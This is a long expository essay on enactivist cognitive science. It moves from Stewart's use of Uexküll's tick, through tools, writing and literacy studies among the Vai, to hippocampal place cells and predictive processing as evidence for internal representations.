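Stewart's distinctive claim about *H* is that an organism never encounters *e* in itself, only the changes that its own actions make to its senses. He says that these changes are what the world is for that organism. Its world therefore depends on what it can do. In a passage that Course Compendium's *Enaction Paradigm* reproduces, he writes that without action "there is no 'world' and no perception", and that the organism has a part in constructing reality.

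Over a longer period, *G* changes too, because people and animals learn. A tailor moves their fingers over cloth differently from a beginner, and feels things in it that a beginner misses. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the Bringing Forth of Worlds*, emphasises that a history of interaction brings forth a mind as much as a world, a point that the phrase "bringing forth a world" tends to hide.

A computationalist can accept nearly all of this. Robots and chess programs act, register what has changed and act again, and computational models of problem-solving have included this sort of feedback for decades. Computationalists and enactivists disagree about what has to happen between *s* and *a*. Computationalists usually posit an internal model of the surroundings, *e*. Enactivists think that an organism can often manage by exploiting regularities in *H*, as a fielder may catch a ball by keeping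 the angle of view rising steadily. The two equations are too simple to settle the matter, because they make *a* depend only on what the organism senses now. Describing an animal that remembers takes at least one more term, for its internal state, and the two sides disagree about whether that state represents anything.

### The tick

Stewart's favourite illustration of enaction was the tick described by the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934). Uexküll called the world as it exists for a particular animal its *Umwelt*, German for "surroundings". In *Afterword*, Stewart (2019) defines enaction as the process by which an organism brings about its own Umwelt, and calls the tick the prototype.

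The tick cannot see or hear and can only crawl slowly, yet it needs the blood of mammals that are thousands of times its size and move far faster. Stewart explains its success by three cycles of perception and action, each leading to the next: dropping, crawling to bare skin and sucking. Before these cycles, the eyeless tick gets to its lookout using its skin's general sensitivity to light, as Uexküll explains in a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *The mind of other species* (2010).

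| What the tick senses | What it does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Light on its skin | Climbs | It reaches a perch, such as the top of a blade of grass |
| Butyric acid, which mammals' sweat glands give off | Lets go and drops | It lands, with luck, on a mammal |
| A rough surface | Keeps crawling | It comes to a smooth patch, usually bare skin |
| A smooth surface | Stops and bores in | It reaches the liquid underneath |
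| Liquid at 37 °C | Sucks | It fills with what is usually blood |

Each action puts the tick where it can pick up the next signal. The tick can complete the sequence without knowing that mammals exist or where their bare skin is.

Lenay quotes Varela's distinction between an organism's environment, as an outside observer describes it, and its world, which exists only in relation to the organism. When a tick lands on a wet brown spaniel, the spaniel is part of the tick's environment, but hardly any of that description applies to the tick's world. That world contains a smell to drop at, a surface to cross, a place to bore and something warm to suck. Even blood isn't quite part of it, since Uexküll reported that ticks will drink other liquids through a membrane if the temperature is right.

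The example also shows that Stewart's slogan about action needs some care. A tick may wait motionless on its perch for a very long time. When the smell reaches it, the tick senses the smell before it moves, so in this case perception doesn't seem to require a prior movement. Stewart could reply that the smell is part of the tick's world only because the tick can drop in response, and that a creature with no possible response to it would not be perceiving anything. This is a reasonable reading, but it makes perception depend on what the animal can do, not on what it is doing at the time.

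Real ticks are more complicated than Uexküll's. Among the hundreds of species, some have simple eyes, some pursue their hosts over the ground, and many respond to the carbon dioxide in an animal's breath. These details enlarge the tick's world without changing the principle, but they are a reason to treat his tick as an illustration rather than evidence.

Stewart distinguished strictly between describing a clever arrangement and explaining it. In the 2019 paper, he commented on a set of articles about "simplexity", the achievement of impressive results by apparently simple means. He agreed that the tick was a good example, but found no substantial sign in the articles that the concept explained anything. He thought it marked situations that still need an explanation. One could also ask whether enaction explains anything. The table describes what the tick does, but it doesn't explain how the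 smell of butyric acid makes the legs let go, or how ticks came to have this sequence of reactions rather than another. To explain that, a biologist needs to study the tick's nervous system and evolutionary history. The enactive account helps by identifying what needs explaining, which is a chain of responses rather than a search for mammals.

### Adding actions

If an organism's world depends on what it can do, giving it more actions should enlarge its world even when its senses stay the same. Suppose the tick on its perch could turn while smelling. The smell would get stronger as it turned one way and weaker as it turned the other, so the smell would now come from a direction. If the tick could also walk towards the smell before dropping, the source would become something to approach or leave. If it could retrace its steps and find the same smell again, there would be something like a place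 to go back to. The chemical sensor is the same throughout, but the tick's own actions can now make more differences.

Suppose instead that the tick gained a sensor that distinguished deer from dogs, but still dropped on both in the same way. On Stewart's account, its world would be no bigger. Many computationalists would say that the tick now had information it wasn't using. On either view, the sensor would matter if a later change led the tick to wait for deer.

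Most animals have more than one chain of reactions. *From the harmony to the tension* describes how Uexküll gave an animal several "functional circles", such as feeding, defence and reproduction, and said that its mood affects which of them an object enters. In one of his examples, a hermit crab comes across a sea anemone. If the crab has lost the anemones that protect its shell, it plants the new one there. If it has lost the shell itself, it tries to crawl inside the anemone. If it is starving, it eats the anemone. The crab sees more or less the same thing each time, but the anemone can be three different things to the crab because the crab can do three different things with it.

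Uexküll compared humans with other animals in the same way, by picturing a furnished room as a person, a dog and a fly would find it. The person finds chairs to sit on, plates to eat from, books to read and a desk to write at. The dog can also use the chairs and plates, but to the dog a bookcase is mostly an obstacle. To the fly, nearly everything except the lamp and the food is a surface to walk on. Uexküll concluded that an animal can distinguish about as many objects as it has actions to perform. People had to invent reading, so the example also shows that a repertoire of actions can grow within a lifetime or a culture. Stewart's chapter follows that growth from the first cells to writing.

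*Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* explains that how an organism senses and moves limits which features of its surroundings it can perceive, so only some of them belong to its world. A computationalist can accept this modest reading and say that the room contains all the objects whether or not a fly is in it, and that different animals pick out, or represent, different parts of it. Stewart wanted a stronger conclusion, that the organism helps to construct reality, but the tick example alone doesn't support it. If a world comes from the interaction of an organism and its surroundings, those surroundings must already exist, as the mammal did before the tick smelled it.

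### Experience and the question of whose world it is

The word "world" has had two meanings so far. The table of the tick's signals and responses lists things that a biologist can observe. Stewart's definition of enaction refers to a "lived-world of experience", and nobody has observed what it is like to be a tick, or whether it is like anything. Stewart and colleagues name this gap between first-person lived experience and third-person natural science as one of the three themes that distinguish enaction. Course Compendium uses it to separate enaction from related approaches. Gibson's psychology leaves out the first-person point of view. Phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, starts from that point of view and has difficulty taking natural science fully into account. Enactivists want to move back and forth between lived experience and natural science, using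 each to correct the other.

Lenay doubts that the loop is enough for experience. He worked with Stewart for years and wrote the paper as a tribute to him, so the objection comes from someone who wants the programme to succeed. Seeing a predator at a distance means being aware that it might come closer and that one might run. Lenay argues that value and purpose need such possibilities, because a goal is something one might fail to reach and a danger is something that might not happen.

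In the two equations, the tick is in one condition and makes one response at each moment. An observer can compare what happened with what might have happened, and so knows that the tick could have landed on a stone, but nothing in the loop lets the tick make that comparison. The tick's survival is at stake, but Lenay says that enactivists don't explain how they get from there to the tick having a stake in it. In Lenay's view, Di Paolo's adaptivity doesn't solve this problem, because a cell that responds to the risk of dying may also be following a single path whose alternatives only an observer can see.

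The objection seems strong against the claim that the tick's loop is sufficient for a lived world, but it is weaker against the more limited claim that any lived world depends on such loops. Lenay also proposes that the experience of objects at a distance depends on interactions between organisms from the start. If so, an account that starts from a solitary organism and its loop leaves out something essential.

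### From the cell to the biologist

The editors' second theme is that one framework could cover everything from cells to societies. This looks possible because the loop applies to a bacterium in sugar, a crab with an anemone and two people in conversation. But a description that fits all three explains little about what is special to any of them. The framework becomes informative only with an account of what changes from cells to societies, such as what a nervous system makes possible that a single cell can't do.

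The third theme is reflexivity, and the editors speak of its "difficulties". A theory is reflexive if it applies to itself. Most scientific theories don't have to be reflexive. A theory of the tides, for example, need not cover the people who study tides. But a theory of cognition is itself a product of cognition, so a complete one has to cover the thinking that produced it. The editors describe this as a circle. Enactivists begin with elementary forms of life, follow life as it becomes more complex, and eventually arrive at a biologist who is studying elementary forms of life. Lenay says that Stewart's method was always to take the observer's point of view into account, both as a criticism of science and as a personal commitment.

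The same circularity applies to computationalists, since on their own view the computational theory is a set of representations in their heads. Thompson thinks that a representational model of the mind undermines its own account of science. For example, if a theorist says that people only ever perceive a model constructed by the brain, then the brain this theorist has read about and seen in scans is also part of the model, and it is hard to say what the theory is about. But most computationalists needn't say this. They can hold that people perceive brains and scans through representations that are often accurate, and that the theory is one more representation that could be right or wrong.

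Reflexivity is awkward for enactivists too. Uexküll could describe the tick's small world only because he could see what it left out, which would have been impossible if humans were as confined to their own world as the tick is to its own. Biologists also study the worlds of crabs and flies, and chemists measure acids that they can't smell. People apparently keep finding out about parts of reality that have little to do with staying alive, and this looks like the traditional picture of science, in which we gradually discover more of a single world.

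Stewart's account does allow for part of this. When a chemist measures butyric acid, putting a sample in an instrument changes what she sees on the dial, so she has acquired a new loop between action and sensation. Human beings can keep acquiring such loops. Her knowledge of the tick would then be enacted in the same sense as the tick's response to a mammal. That makes the enactive view consistent when applied to itself. But it doesn't show that the acid's existence depended on anyone's instruments, and a realist will say that the instruments work because the acid existed independently of them.

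The editors also move quickly over much of their circle. To complete it, enactivists have to explain how creatures with only a few reactions could have had descendants who study them scientifically.

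## Stewart's account of cognition from the first cells to writing

Stewart's chapter goes, in the words of its title, "From the Origin of Life to Consciousness and Writing". Maturana and Varela had already covered most of this range in *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), from cells through multicellular organisms, nervous systems and animal societies to language and self-awareness. Stewart adds writing, and his work as a whole gives tools a much larger role.

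For Stewart, an organism's world depends on what it can do, so a new stage begins when living things can do something their ancestors couldn't. The loop of sensing and acting continues throughout. But to be more than a timeline, the sequence must also explain how each new kind of action grew out of the old ones. Stewart argues mostly about the beginning and the end, claiming that life is already cognition and that tools and social institutions made human thought possible. The middle, from the first many-celled bodies to animal signals, is largely natural history, and a computationalist could accept most of it.

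### From one cell to many

If life is cognition, cognition began with the first cells. Whether life is cognition is disputed, but the idea is attractive in an account of origins because a mind never has to appear in a creature that had none. The drawback is that "cognition" at this stage means only what a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar, so remembering, imagining and reasoning all remain to be explained.

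The next step is a body of many cells. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, which Maturana and Varela discuss, forms one every time it runs out of food. Its cells otherwise live separately in the soil, eating bacteria. Some of the starving cells release pulses of a chemical, and their neighbours move towards it and release more, until as many as a hundred thousand cells have gathered into a slug a few millimetres long. The slug crawls towards light and warmth. Then roughly a fifth of the cells form a stalk and die, and the others become spores at the top, from which they may reach a place with more food.

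Travelling as one body and lifting spores into the air are new actions, and they give the surface of the soil a significance it did not have for a feeding cell. The slug's behaviour is also clearly continuous with that of single cells, since the slug moves only because its cells still sense chemicals and move. It is less clear whose survival gives this behaviour its meaning. It can't be that of the stalk cells, because they die. Maturana and Varela left open whether a many-celled organism is autopoietic in the same sense as a cell, which also leaves open whether "life = cognition" applies to the slug, to its cells or to both.

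Many-celled organisms also develop, and Stewart uses development to argue against genetic explanation. The stalk cells and spores of a slime mould can have the same genes, and whether a cell becomes one or the other depends on its condition when it starved and on its neighbours. Geneticists usually work by comparing organisms. Fruit flies with a damaged copy of one gene have white eyes instead of red ones, so the gene explains the difference in colour, but it doesn't explain how a fly comes to have eyes at all. This is a good argument against treating the genes as a complete plan of the organism. It is a weaker argument for rejecting all uses of the word "information" in genetics, because cells do translate DNA sequences into proteins by a nearly universal code.

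### Nerves and signals

A large body has a problem with distance. A small molecule in water wanders at random, and the time it typically takes to cover a distance *x* is about

*t* = *x*² / 2*D*

where *D*, which measures how fast the molecule spreads, is around 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. Crossing a bacterium, a thousandth of a millimetre wide, takes about half a thousandth of a second. Crossing one centimetre takes about fourteen hours. A slow nerve fibre carries a signal over the same centimetre in about a fiftieth of a second, so an animal with nerves can pull back a tentacle while there is still time. Fast movement of a large body is the new kind of action, and things that move fast, such as prey, become part of the animal's world.

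Maturana and Varela thought that organisms can behave without nerves. They compare animals with arrowhead, a water plant that grows one kind of leaf under water and another in the air. The plant adjusts to its conditions as an animal does, but only by growing. Nerves make adjustment quick, and because nerve cells also act on one another, an animal can respond to the same thing in many ways, as the hermit crab does with the anemone. This account describes what nervous systems make possible but doesn't show that they work without representations.

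Animals can also respond to what other animals do. A honeybee that has found flowers returns to the dark hive and runs straight along the vertical comb, waggling its abdomen. The angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the flowers and the sun, and a longer run means a greater distance. Bees that follow the dance fly to flowers they have never visited, so communication extends their world beyond what they have sensed themselves. Computationalists say that the dance represents where the flowers are, while Maturana and Varela describe it as one animal's behaviour triggering another's in a pattern that benefits the colony.

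Signalling is older than nerves. In quorum sensing, bacteria release a chemical and change their behaviour together once enough of it has built up around them. Some bacteria that live inside a squid start to glow this way. Protevi (2014), in *Extending the DSC paradigm*, a commentary on Stewart's work, connects quorum sensing with his ideas about social cognition. Communication therefore doesn't fit neatly after the nervous system in a sequence of stages, though Stewart's principle doesn't require one stage to end before the next begins.

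Stewart used the word "social" strictly. In *An enquiry concerning the nature of conceptual categories* (Stewart, 2014), he recalls that he and Pierre Steiner had argued that an ant colony is not a society, because it consists only of interactions between individuals. Human beings, on his view, become fully human only by growing up within social structures that exist before they are born. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because a colony also helps to make its members what they are. Whether a female honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker, for example, depends on how the colony feeds it. A better contrast might be that people can break, criticise and change the rules of their society, and bees apparently can't. The important difference would then be language, not group life as such.

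Froese, in *Breathing new life into cognitive science*, also makes social interaction part of what turns life into mind. Enactivists who argue this are responding to what they call the "cognitive gap", the distance between a cell that regulates itself and a person who plans a holiday. Interaction between organisms is a plausible way to close the gap, but it is not enough by itself, because bees and bacteria interact constantly and have not developed human-like cognition.

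### Tools in hand and tools put down

Stewart argues most fully for the step to tools. *Technical artefacts and perceptual experience* (Khatchatourov and Stewart, 2007) begins with the claim that an animal's organs for sensing and moving are attached to its body and are the same throughout its species. Human artefacts change both conditions.

The first change is that people can keep adding to what they sense and do, limited only by what they can invent and make. A hammer adds an action, and a microscope adds something to see. Khatchatourov and Stewart think tools also shape how things look to people who aren't using them. To a skier, a mountain looks like something to ski down, even in summer with the skis in a cupboard. They conclude that people today have hardly any "natural" perceptions left.

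The second change is that a tool, unlike a paw, can be put down and redesigned. A carpenter using a chisel attends to the wood and barely notices the chisel, which works almost as part of the hand. If the chisel skids, the carpenter can put it down, look at the edge, sharpen it and go back to the wood. Khatchatourov and Stewart describe learning as this alternation between a tool "in hand" and a tool "put down", and they use it to explain why technical change can speed up.

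This explains how one stage grows out of another. The tool joins the old sensorimotor loop, and because it is detachable, someone can improve it separately. But detachable tools are not uniquely human. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, use them to pull grubs out of holes and sometimes keep them for later, yet they have developed no technology comparable to ours. People seem to be special in that their improvements accumulate, and having detachable tools doesn't guarantee that.

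The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan influenced the Compiègne group with his account of the accumulation. According to Lenay's *Leroi-Gourhan* (2018), the archaeologist explained human memory, anticipation and language by the gradual separation of social memory from the organism, with no sudden leap. A stone tool keeps some trace of the actions that made it. A child who finds one can handle it, see where the flakes came off and try to copy it, so part of what the group knows lies outside any one body and outlasts the tool's makers.

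In *4E Cognition in the Lower Palaeolithic*, Wynn, Overmann and Malafouris date the first stone tools to about three and a half million years ago and report that some archaeologists see them as a "cognitive Rubicon" between our ancestors and other apes. We can't tell from the stones alone whether this is right, because researchers in Brazil have watched wild capuchin monkeys smash stones together and leave sharp flakes that look like early human ones, although they did not see the monkeys cut anything with them. Whether striking stones together changed how the striker thought probably depends on what happened to the flakes afterwards.

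### Language and the self

The Compiègne group counted languages as a kind of tool. Their classification of artefacts, which *technology interface enaction* (2008) summarises, includes extensions of the body such as instruments, changes to the environment such as roads and fields, and signs such as languages, codes and pictures. In practice these work as one system, as when strangers use signposts to find their way along roads.

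Maturana distinguished language from the signals of bees. Animals coordinate what they do, and in his account language begins when they also coordinate how they coordinate. If two people are carrying a table downstairs and one says "Slower!", this changes how they carry it, much as an alarm call changes what a bird does. "When I say stop, put your end down first" tells the other person how to respond to a later instruction. People who can talk in this way can agree on rules, correct each other's use of a word and discuss an action that nobody is performing. This explains why language would be new, but it describes what speakers do and leaves open how anyone learns to do it or whether it requires inner representations.

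Stewart's title lists consciousness just before writing, although his definition of enaction gives even a tick a "lived-world of experience". The two are consistent if consciousness in the title means reflective awareness, the ability to notice that one is having an experience. Maturana and Varela connected this ability with language. Someone who can describe what people do can also describe themselves, and so become an object of their own attention.

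The Oxford archaeologist Lambros Malafouris has recently tried to explain the same ability by starting from tools. In the title of his book *People Are STRANGE* (MIT Press, February 2026), "STRANGE" stands for "Situated TRANsactional Genesis", which means roughly that a self comes about through a person's dealings with the material world and does not exist before them. In an interview in Hertford College's *Lambros Malafouris, People Are STRANGE*, he defines self-consciousness as awareness of experiencing and of being the one who experiences. He agrees with Stewart that material things help to make the mind, but he begins with people handling things, whereas Stewart begins with the cell.

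Early stoneworkers matter to Stewart's account because each flake a knapper strikes from a cobble leaves a scar whose edge determines where the next blow can land. In *How Things Shape the Mind* (2013), Malafouris argued that the knapper need not start with a finished design, because the intention forms as they work the stone. The worker also holds the visible result of what they have just done, which could plausibly help them notice themselves as the one doing it.

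The evidence shows only that this is plausible. In an article also called *People are STRANGE*, Malafouris concedes that archaeology cannot directly test for self-identification, and proposes combining the material record with anthropology and experiments in which people make ancient tools today. But such experiments show what knapping is like for modern adults, who are already self-conscious. Since the 1970s, psychologists have also found that chimpanzees, which don't knap in the wild, can use a mirror to find a mark on their own faces. Some form of self-recognition can therefore develop without stoneworking, though this may be much thinner than the awareness Malafouris has in mind.

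### What a list can do

Speech is hard to inspect because a long sentence is over by the time a listener notices something odd about its beginning. A written sentence remains available, so Khatchatourov and Stewart's distinction applies to it very well. Writing turns language in hand into language that someone can put down, look at and repair.

The anthropologist Jack Goody made the best-known case that writing changed thought. In northern Ghana he had recorded the Bagre, a long recitation of the LoDagaa people. Reciters regarded their performances as the same, but the recordings differed a great deal. Without a text, nobody could compare versions side by side. In *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977), Goody argued that writing makes such comparison possible, and that comparison encourages people to look for contradictions.

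He paid particular attention to forms of writing that don't copy speech, especially lists and tables. People rarely talk in lists, but lists are among the oldest written texts. A list has a beginning, an end and a boundary, so someone writing down all the vegetables has to decide whether to include tomatoes, a question that hardly arises while cooking. A reader can also start a written list from the bottom, count the items, or sort them by their first sound instead of their use.

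A table goes further because it classifies each item by both row and column, which makes empty cells visible. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the chemical elements in 1869, he left gaps for undiscovered elements and predicted some of their properties. Those gaps would probably have gone unnoticed in conversation.

Goody was also suspicious of the tables anthropologists make to describe people who don't write. A table of opposites, with "right, man, sky" in one column and "left, woman, earth" in the other, fixes each word in one place. Speakers may match the same words differently on different occasions without noticing a conflict, so the neat system may come from writing the table.

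Stewart needs an argument of this kind, since a device that merely stored speech would hardly count as a new stage of cognition. Goody's argument was readily available to him. The French translation of Goody's book is called *La Raison graphique*, "graphic reason", and Bruno Bachimont modelled his phrase "computational reason" on it. Froese mentions that Bachimont and Gapenne edited the series in which Stewart published *Questioning Life and Cognition*. But in the 2014 paper, his fullest treatment of abstract thought, Stewart looks for the origin of abstract categories mainly in social life, particularly the use of money, rather than in writing.

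### Readers who never went to school

Goody's claim was about history, but psychologists had a version about individuals that they could test. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria travelled to Uzbekistan and gave reasoning problems to peasants, some of whom had had a little schooling. In one problem, he told them that all bears in the far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Peasants who couldn't read often declined to answer, saying they had never been there. Those with some schooling usually answered "white".

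Literacy might explain the difference, but so might schooling, because the peasants who had been to school had learned to read in a classroom, where teachers ask this kind of artificial question. Many had also begun working on collective farms. To separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, a researcher needs to study people who can read but have never been to school.

The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found them among the Vai of north-western Liberia. In her 1968 essay *The Cognitive Consequences of Literacy* (Scribner, 1992), Scribner had already taken up the sociologist C. Wright Mills's call for a concept of mind with social processes built into it. She and Cole planned their fieldwork, which ran from 1973 to 1978, with Luria's expedition in mind, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018).

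The Vai had invented their own script in the early nineteenth century. It has about two hundred signs, each standing for a syllable. Men usually learned it from a friend or relative over some weeks or months, and used it for letters and for family and business records. Many Vai, who are mostly Muslim, learned to read Arabic in Qur'anic schools, often without understanding the language. Others learned English in government schools. A little over a quarter of the men could read at least one of the three scripts, and about half of those who could read Vai had no formal schooling. By comparing these groups with one another and with people who couldn't read, the researchers could separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling.

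Scribner and Cole (1978) combined anthropological fieldwork with psychological experiments. The anthropologist Michael Smith lived in a Vai town and studied who read and wrote, and why. His *An Ethnography of Literacy in a Vai Town* (1978) was the project's first working paper. The psychologists surveyed more than six hundred adults and tested them on abilities that literacy is supposed to improve, such as sorting objects by abstract features, remembering lists and reasoning from premises. According to the summary of *The Psychology of Literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1981), they tested more than a thousand people in all over four years.

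People who could read Vai or Arabic did not do better on all the tests, as they should have if literacy transformed the mind in general. No test separated all the readers from all the non-readers. Schooling in English made more difference than literacy in Vai or Arabic, especially when the researchers asked people to explain their answers, but it did not help with everything. People who had lived in towns also did better at some of the sorting tests, whatever they could read.

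Scribner and Cole then looked at what people actually did with each script and designed new tests that called on the same skills. These tests did reveal differences.

| Test | Readers with an advantage | What their reading had trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, in person or by letter | Vai script | Writing letters that a distant reader can follow |
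| Remembering a list that grows by one word each time | Arabic, from Qur'anic schools | Learning the Qur'an by heart, a little at a time |
| Understanding a spoken sentence broken up into syllables | Vai script | Reading syllables with no gaps between words |
| Explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical Vai sentence | Vai script | Discussing whether a text is correct |

Schooling also helped with some of these, but the pattern still suggests that people get better at what a particular kind of reading makes them practise. Among memory tests, readers of Arabic had an advantage only on those that resembled their lessons. Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy is a set of practices, each with its own skills, and that researchers had often credited reading with the effects of schooling.

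The study is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read makes people think more logically, but it has two limitations. The men who chose to learn the Vai script may already have differed from their neighbours, for example in how much they liked explaining things. That would cast doubt on the specific advantages the study found, but not on its finding that there was no general one. The tests also compared people in the same towns, so they would have missed any effect of literacy on how everyone there argued or kept accounts, because non-readers would have benefited too.

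The main limit is that the Vai used their script for a restricted set of purposes and had no body of written literature. Goody, who had worked with Scribner and Cole on the records that one Vai man, Ansumana Sonie, kept for a Muslim association, made a similar point in reply. His claim was about what happens when a society accumulates texts over many generations. A Vai letter-writer has a script but not the dictionaries, star tables and collections of proofs that other people have built up through writing, and no one should expect a script to supply these by itself. This reply is fair, but it makes the claim much harder to test.

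Hutchins (2010), an anthropologist of navigation whose chapter closes the book that Stewart's opens, offers a way to think about effects that belong to a practice rather than an individual. He points out that a group can have cognitive properties that none of its members has. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he describes how navigators find a ship's speed, which nobody can judge by feel. They mark two positions on a chart three minutes apart, measure the distance in yards and divide by a hundred, so 1,500 yards gives fifteen knots. The rule works because a nautical mile is about two thousand yards and three minutes are a twentieth of an hour. The navigator needs only a simple division because generations of navigators and chart-makers have arranged the units, the chart and the timing in advance, and testing the navigator's intelligence ashore would miss nearly all of this.

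### Categories, clans and coins

Stewart's 2014 paper belongs at this level, where the unit is a society and its history. He complains that cognitive science, including enaction, has never treated society as fundamental. He asks where people get their most general concepts, such as time, space, number, class and cause. Empiricists say that we build them up from experience, but David Hume had shown that however often one event follows another, we never observe that the first had to produce the second. Immanuel Kant replied that the concepts must come before experience and make it possible. Stewart thinks this only labels what we don't know, because it doesn't explain how creatures like us came to have these concepts.

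The French sociologist Émile Durkheim proposed in 1912 that the concepts Kant thought must precede experience come from society. They precede each individual's experience because every child meets them ready-made, but they still have a natural history. His main evidence concerned Aboriginal Australian societies in which everything in the universe belongs to one clan or another. Some of these societies have two halves, with the white cockatoo and the sun in one and the black cockatoo and the moon in the other. Durkheim inferred that people learned to classify things by extending the groups into which they had already divided themselves. He thought an animal may recognise that two birds look alike without having the idea of a class with members.

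Stewart overstates the case when he calls this about as clear a confirmation as one could ask for. The anthropologist Rodney Needham, who helped to translate Durkheim's earlier essay on classification into English, objected that people who divide themselves into clans must already be able to classify. The ability to classify therefore can't have come from the clans, though the labels and the arrangement may have. Goody's warning about tables also applies, since he directed it partly at Durkheim. A scheme that assigns everything to a clan may owe some of its completeness to the ethnographers who wrote it down.

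Stewart traces the concepts of Western science to buying and selling, following the German philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel. Someone who trades a goat for cloth temporarily ignores that the goat gives milk and the cloth keeps out the cold, and treats them as equal, although they have nothing obvious in common except an amount of value. Both parties also treat the goods as unchanging during the trade. Coins give this pretence a physical form, since a worn coin buys as much as a new one. Sohn-Rethel thought that people made these abstractions in practice before anyone conceived of them, and that Greek philosophers then turned them into the ideas of pure quantity and unchanging substance. Stewart extends the argument to the Renaissance, when capitalism and modern science emerged together, and to financial speculation and automation today. *Forms of thought, forms of social life* (Stewart, 2015)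 restates the argument in French.

This is the most enactive account of abstract thought in Stewart's work, because the concept follows from an action. The historical support comes mostly from timing. The first coins were made in the seventh century BC in what is now western Turkey, and the first Greek philosophers lived in the same region soon afterwards. But many other things were happening there, including the spread of alphabetic writing, to which Goody and his colleague Ian Watt had given much of the credit.

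Older evidence from Mesopotamia is more informative, at least about number. Scribes in the city of Uruk wrote accounts on clay from about 3300 BC, more than two and a half thousand years before coins. They had no single set of numerals. A small round mark stood for ten units in a count of sheep but six in a measure of barley. Scribes kept records for more than a thousand years before they had one system for calculating with any quantity. The early tablets mostly record deliveries and rations, not sales, so written accounts seem to have mattered more here than bargaining. But Mesopotamians also began to use weighed silver as money during the same period, and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

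## The case for internal representations and the dispute over content

Stewart's history of cognition includes many external representations, such as charts and clay tablets, but hardly any internal ones. Most cognitive scientists think this is an omission, because they believe animals had internal representations long before people had external ones. Some of their best evidence comes from rats looking for food.

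### How a rat finds its way back

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that mammals need for some kinds of memory. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in one particular place. One of these "place cells" might fire near the north wall of a box and another in the middle. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later proposed that such cells form a cognitive map, an inner representation of a space's layout that doesn't depend on where the animal is standing.

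A cell isn't part of a map just because it fires when the rat is in one place. A loose floorboard creaks whenever the rat treads on it, and nobody thinks the floorboard represents anything. To justify the word "map", researchers need evidence that the rat uses these cells to deal with places it isn't in, and that the cells can misrepresent a place.

In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found evidence of such use. They put rats in an arena two metres square with 36 identical food wells in the floor. The food was in the same "home" well on every second trial and in a randomly chosen well on the others, so the rats had to get back to the home well from all over the arena. The home well changed daily. While a rat stood still just before setting off, its place cells often fired in a quick sequence that corresponded to a path across the arena. The paths tended to end at the home well and to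 resemble the route the rat then took. The review *Is there a pilot in the brain?* treats this finding, along with a similar one by Adam Johnson and David Redish, as support for the view that place cells help rats to plan routes.

In *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, rats took shorter and shorter paths to a new goal well over the first six trials of a session (the correlation between trial number and path length was −0.905), then stopped improving. Their paths to the random wells didn't get shorter, so the rats were learning where the goal was, not just getting used to the arena.

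The sequences could still be a by-product with no effect on behaviour. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. Mice ran along a virtual corridor and learned to lick for a reward at one location. The researchers identified place cells for particular locations, then used light to activate a small number of them while the mouse was somewhere else. Activating the cells for the rewarded location tended to make the mice lick as if they had arrived there.

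This is about as good a case for an inner representation as one could hope for. The cells' activity corresponds to a place, the rat relies on that activity when it is elsewhere, and it makes mistakes when the activity doesn't match its location. The fielder's method of keeping an angle rising steadily can't explain the rats' success, because nothing visible at the home well distinguishes it from the other 35. A rat can steer by the walls of the room, but it still has to retain something about where the well is relative to them.

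The hippocampal map has some gaps. *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* describes five rats foraging in four rooms with doors that the researchers could close or make one-way. Of the 325 neurons they recorded in the closed-door sessions, 261 were place cells, which encoded where the rat was but not which rooms it could reach from there. The rats still usually took the best route to a new goal, so they must have kept track of the doors in some other way. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal even when the hippocampus isn't working, which suggests that other parts of the brain can perform some of the same functions.

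Unlike a street map, the rat's map also depends on where the animal is trying to go. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded place cells in rats on a honeycomb maze, a floor of hexagonal platforms on which the animal chooses its direction step by step. Each cell's firing varied strongly with the direction of movement, and its preferred directions across the maze converged on a point. These points were scattered across the maze, but their distribution was centred near the goal, and when the researchers moved the goal, the points moved towards the new one.

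Enactivists can welcome this, since they have always said that an animal's world is organised around what it needs. But a partial map centred on a goal can still be right or wrong about where the goal is.

### Prediction and action

Several contributors to the 2010 book wrongly complain that computational models treat organisms as passive. In 1960, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who helped found cognitive psychology, described hammering a nail as a loop. The carpenter checks whether the nail sticks up, strikes it if it does, checks again, and stops when it is flush. The carpenter represents a goal and the current state of the nail, and each blow changes what the next check finds.

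Predictive processing is the representational theory that now gives action the most central role. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, compares these predictions with the input it gets, and adjusts itself to reduce the errors. A "prediction" here is a signal inside the brain, which the person need not be aware of.

Suppose someone reaches for a mug in a dim room. From memory, the mug should be 30 centimetres away, but what the person can see suggests 36. Vision is the more reliable source, with a variance (a measure of how widely its readings scatter) of 2, against 4 for memory. Write *m* for the brain's estimate. The theory has the brain look for the *m* that makes this total error smallest:

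*F*(*m*) = (36 − *m*)² / (2 × 2) + (*m* − 30)² / (2 × 4)

Each term is a squared mismatch divided by twice the variance of its source, so the same mismatch adds more to the total when the source is more reliable. The total is smallest at *m* = 34, which is nearer to what the person sees than to what they remember. In the full theory, the brain minimizes such mismatches at many levels at once, and each level predicts the activity of the one below.

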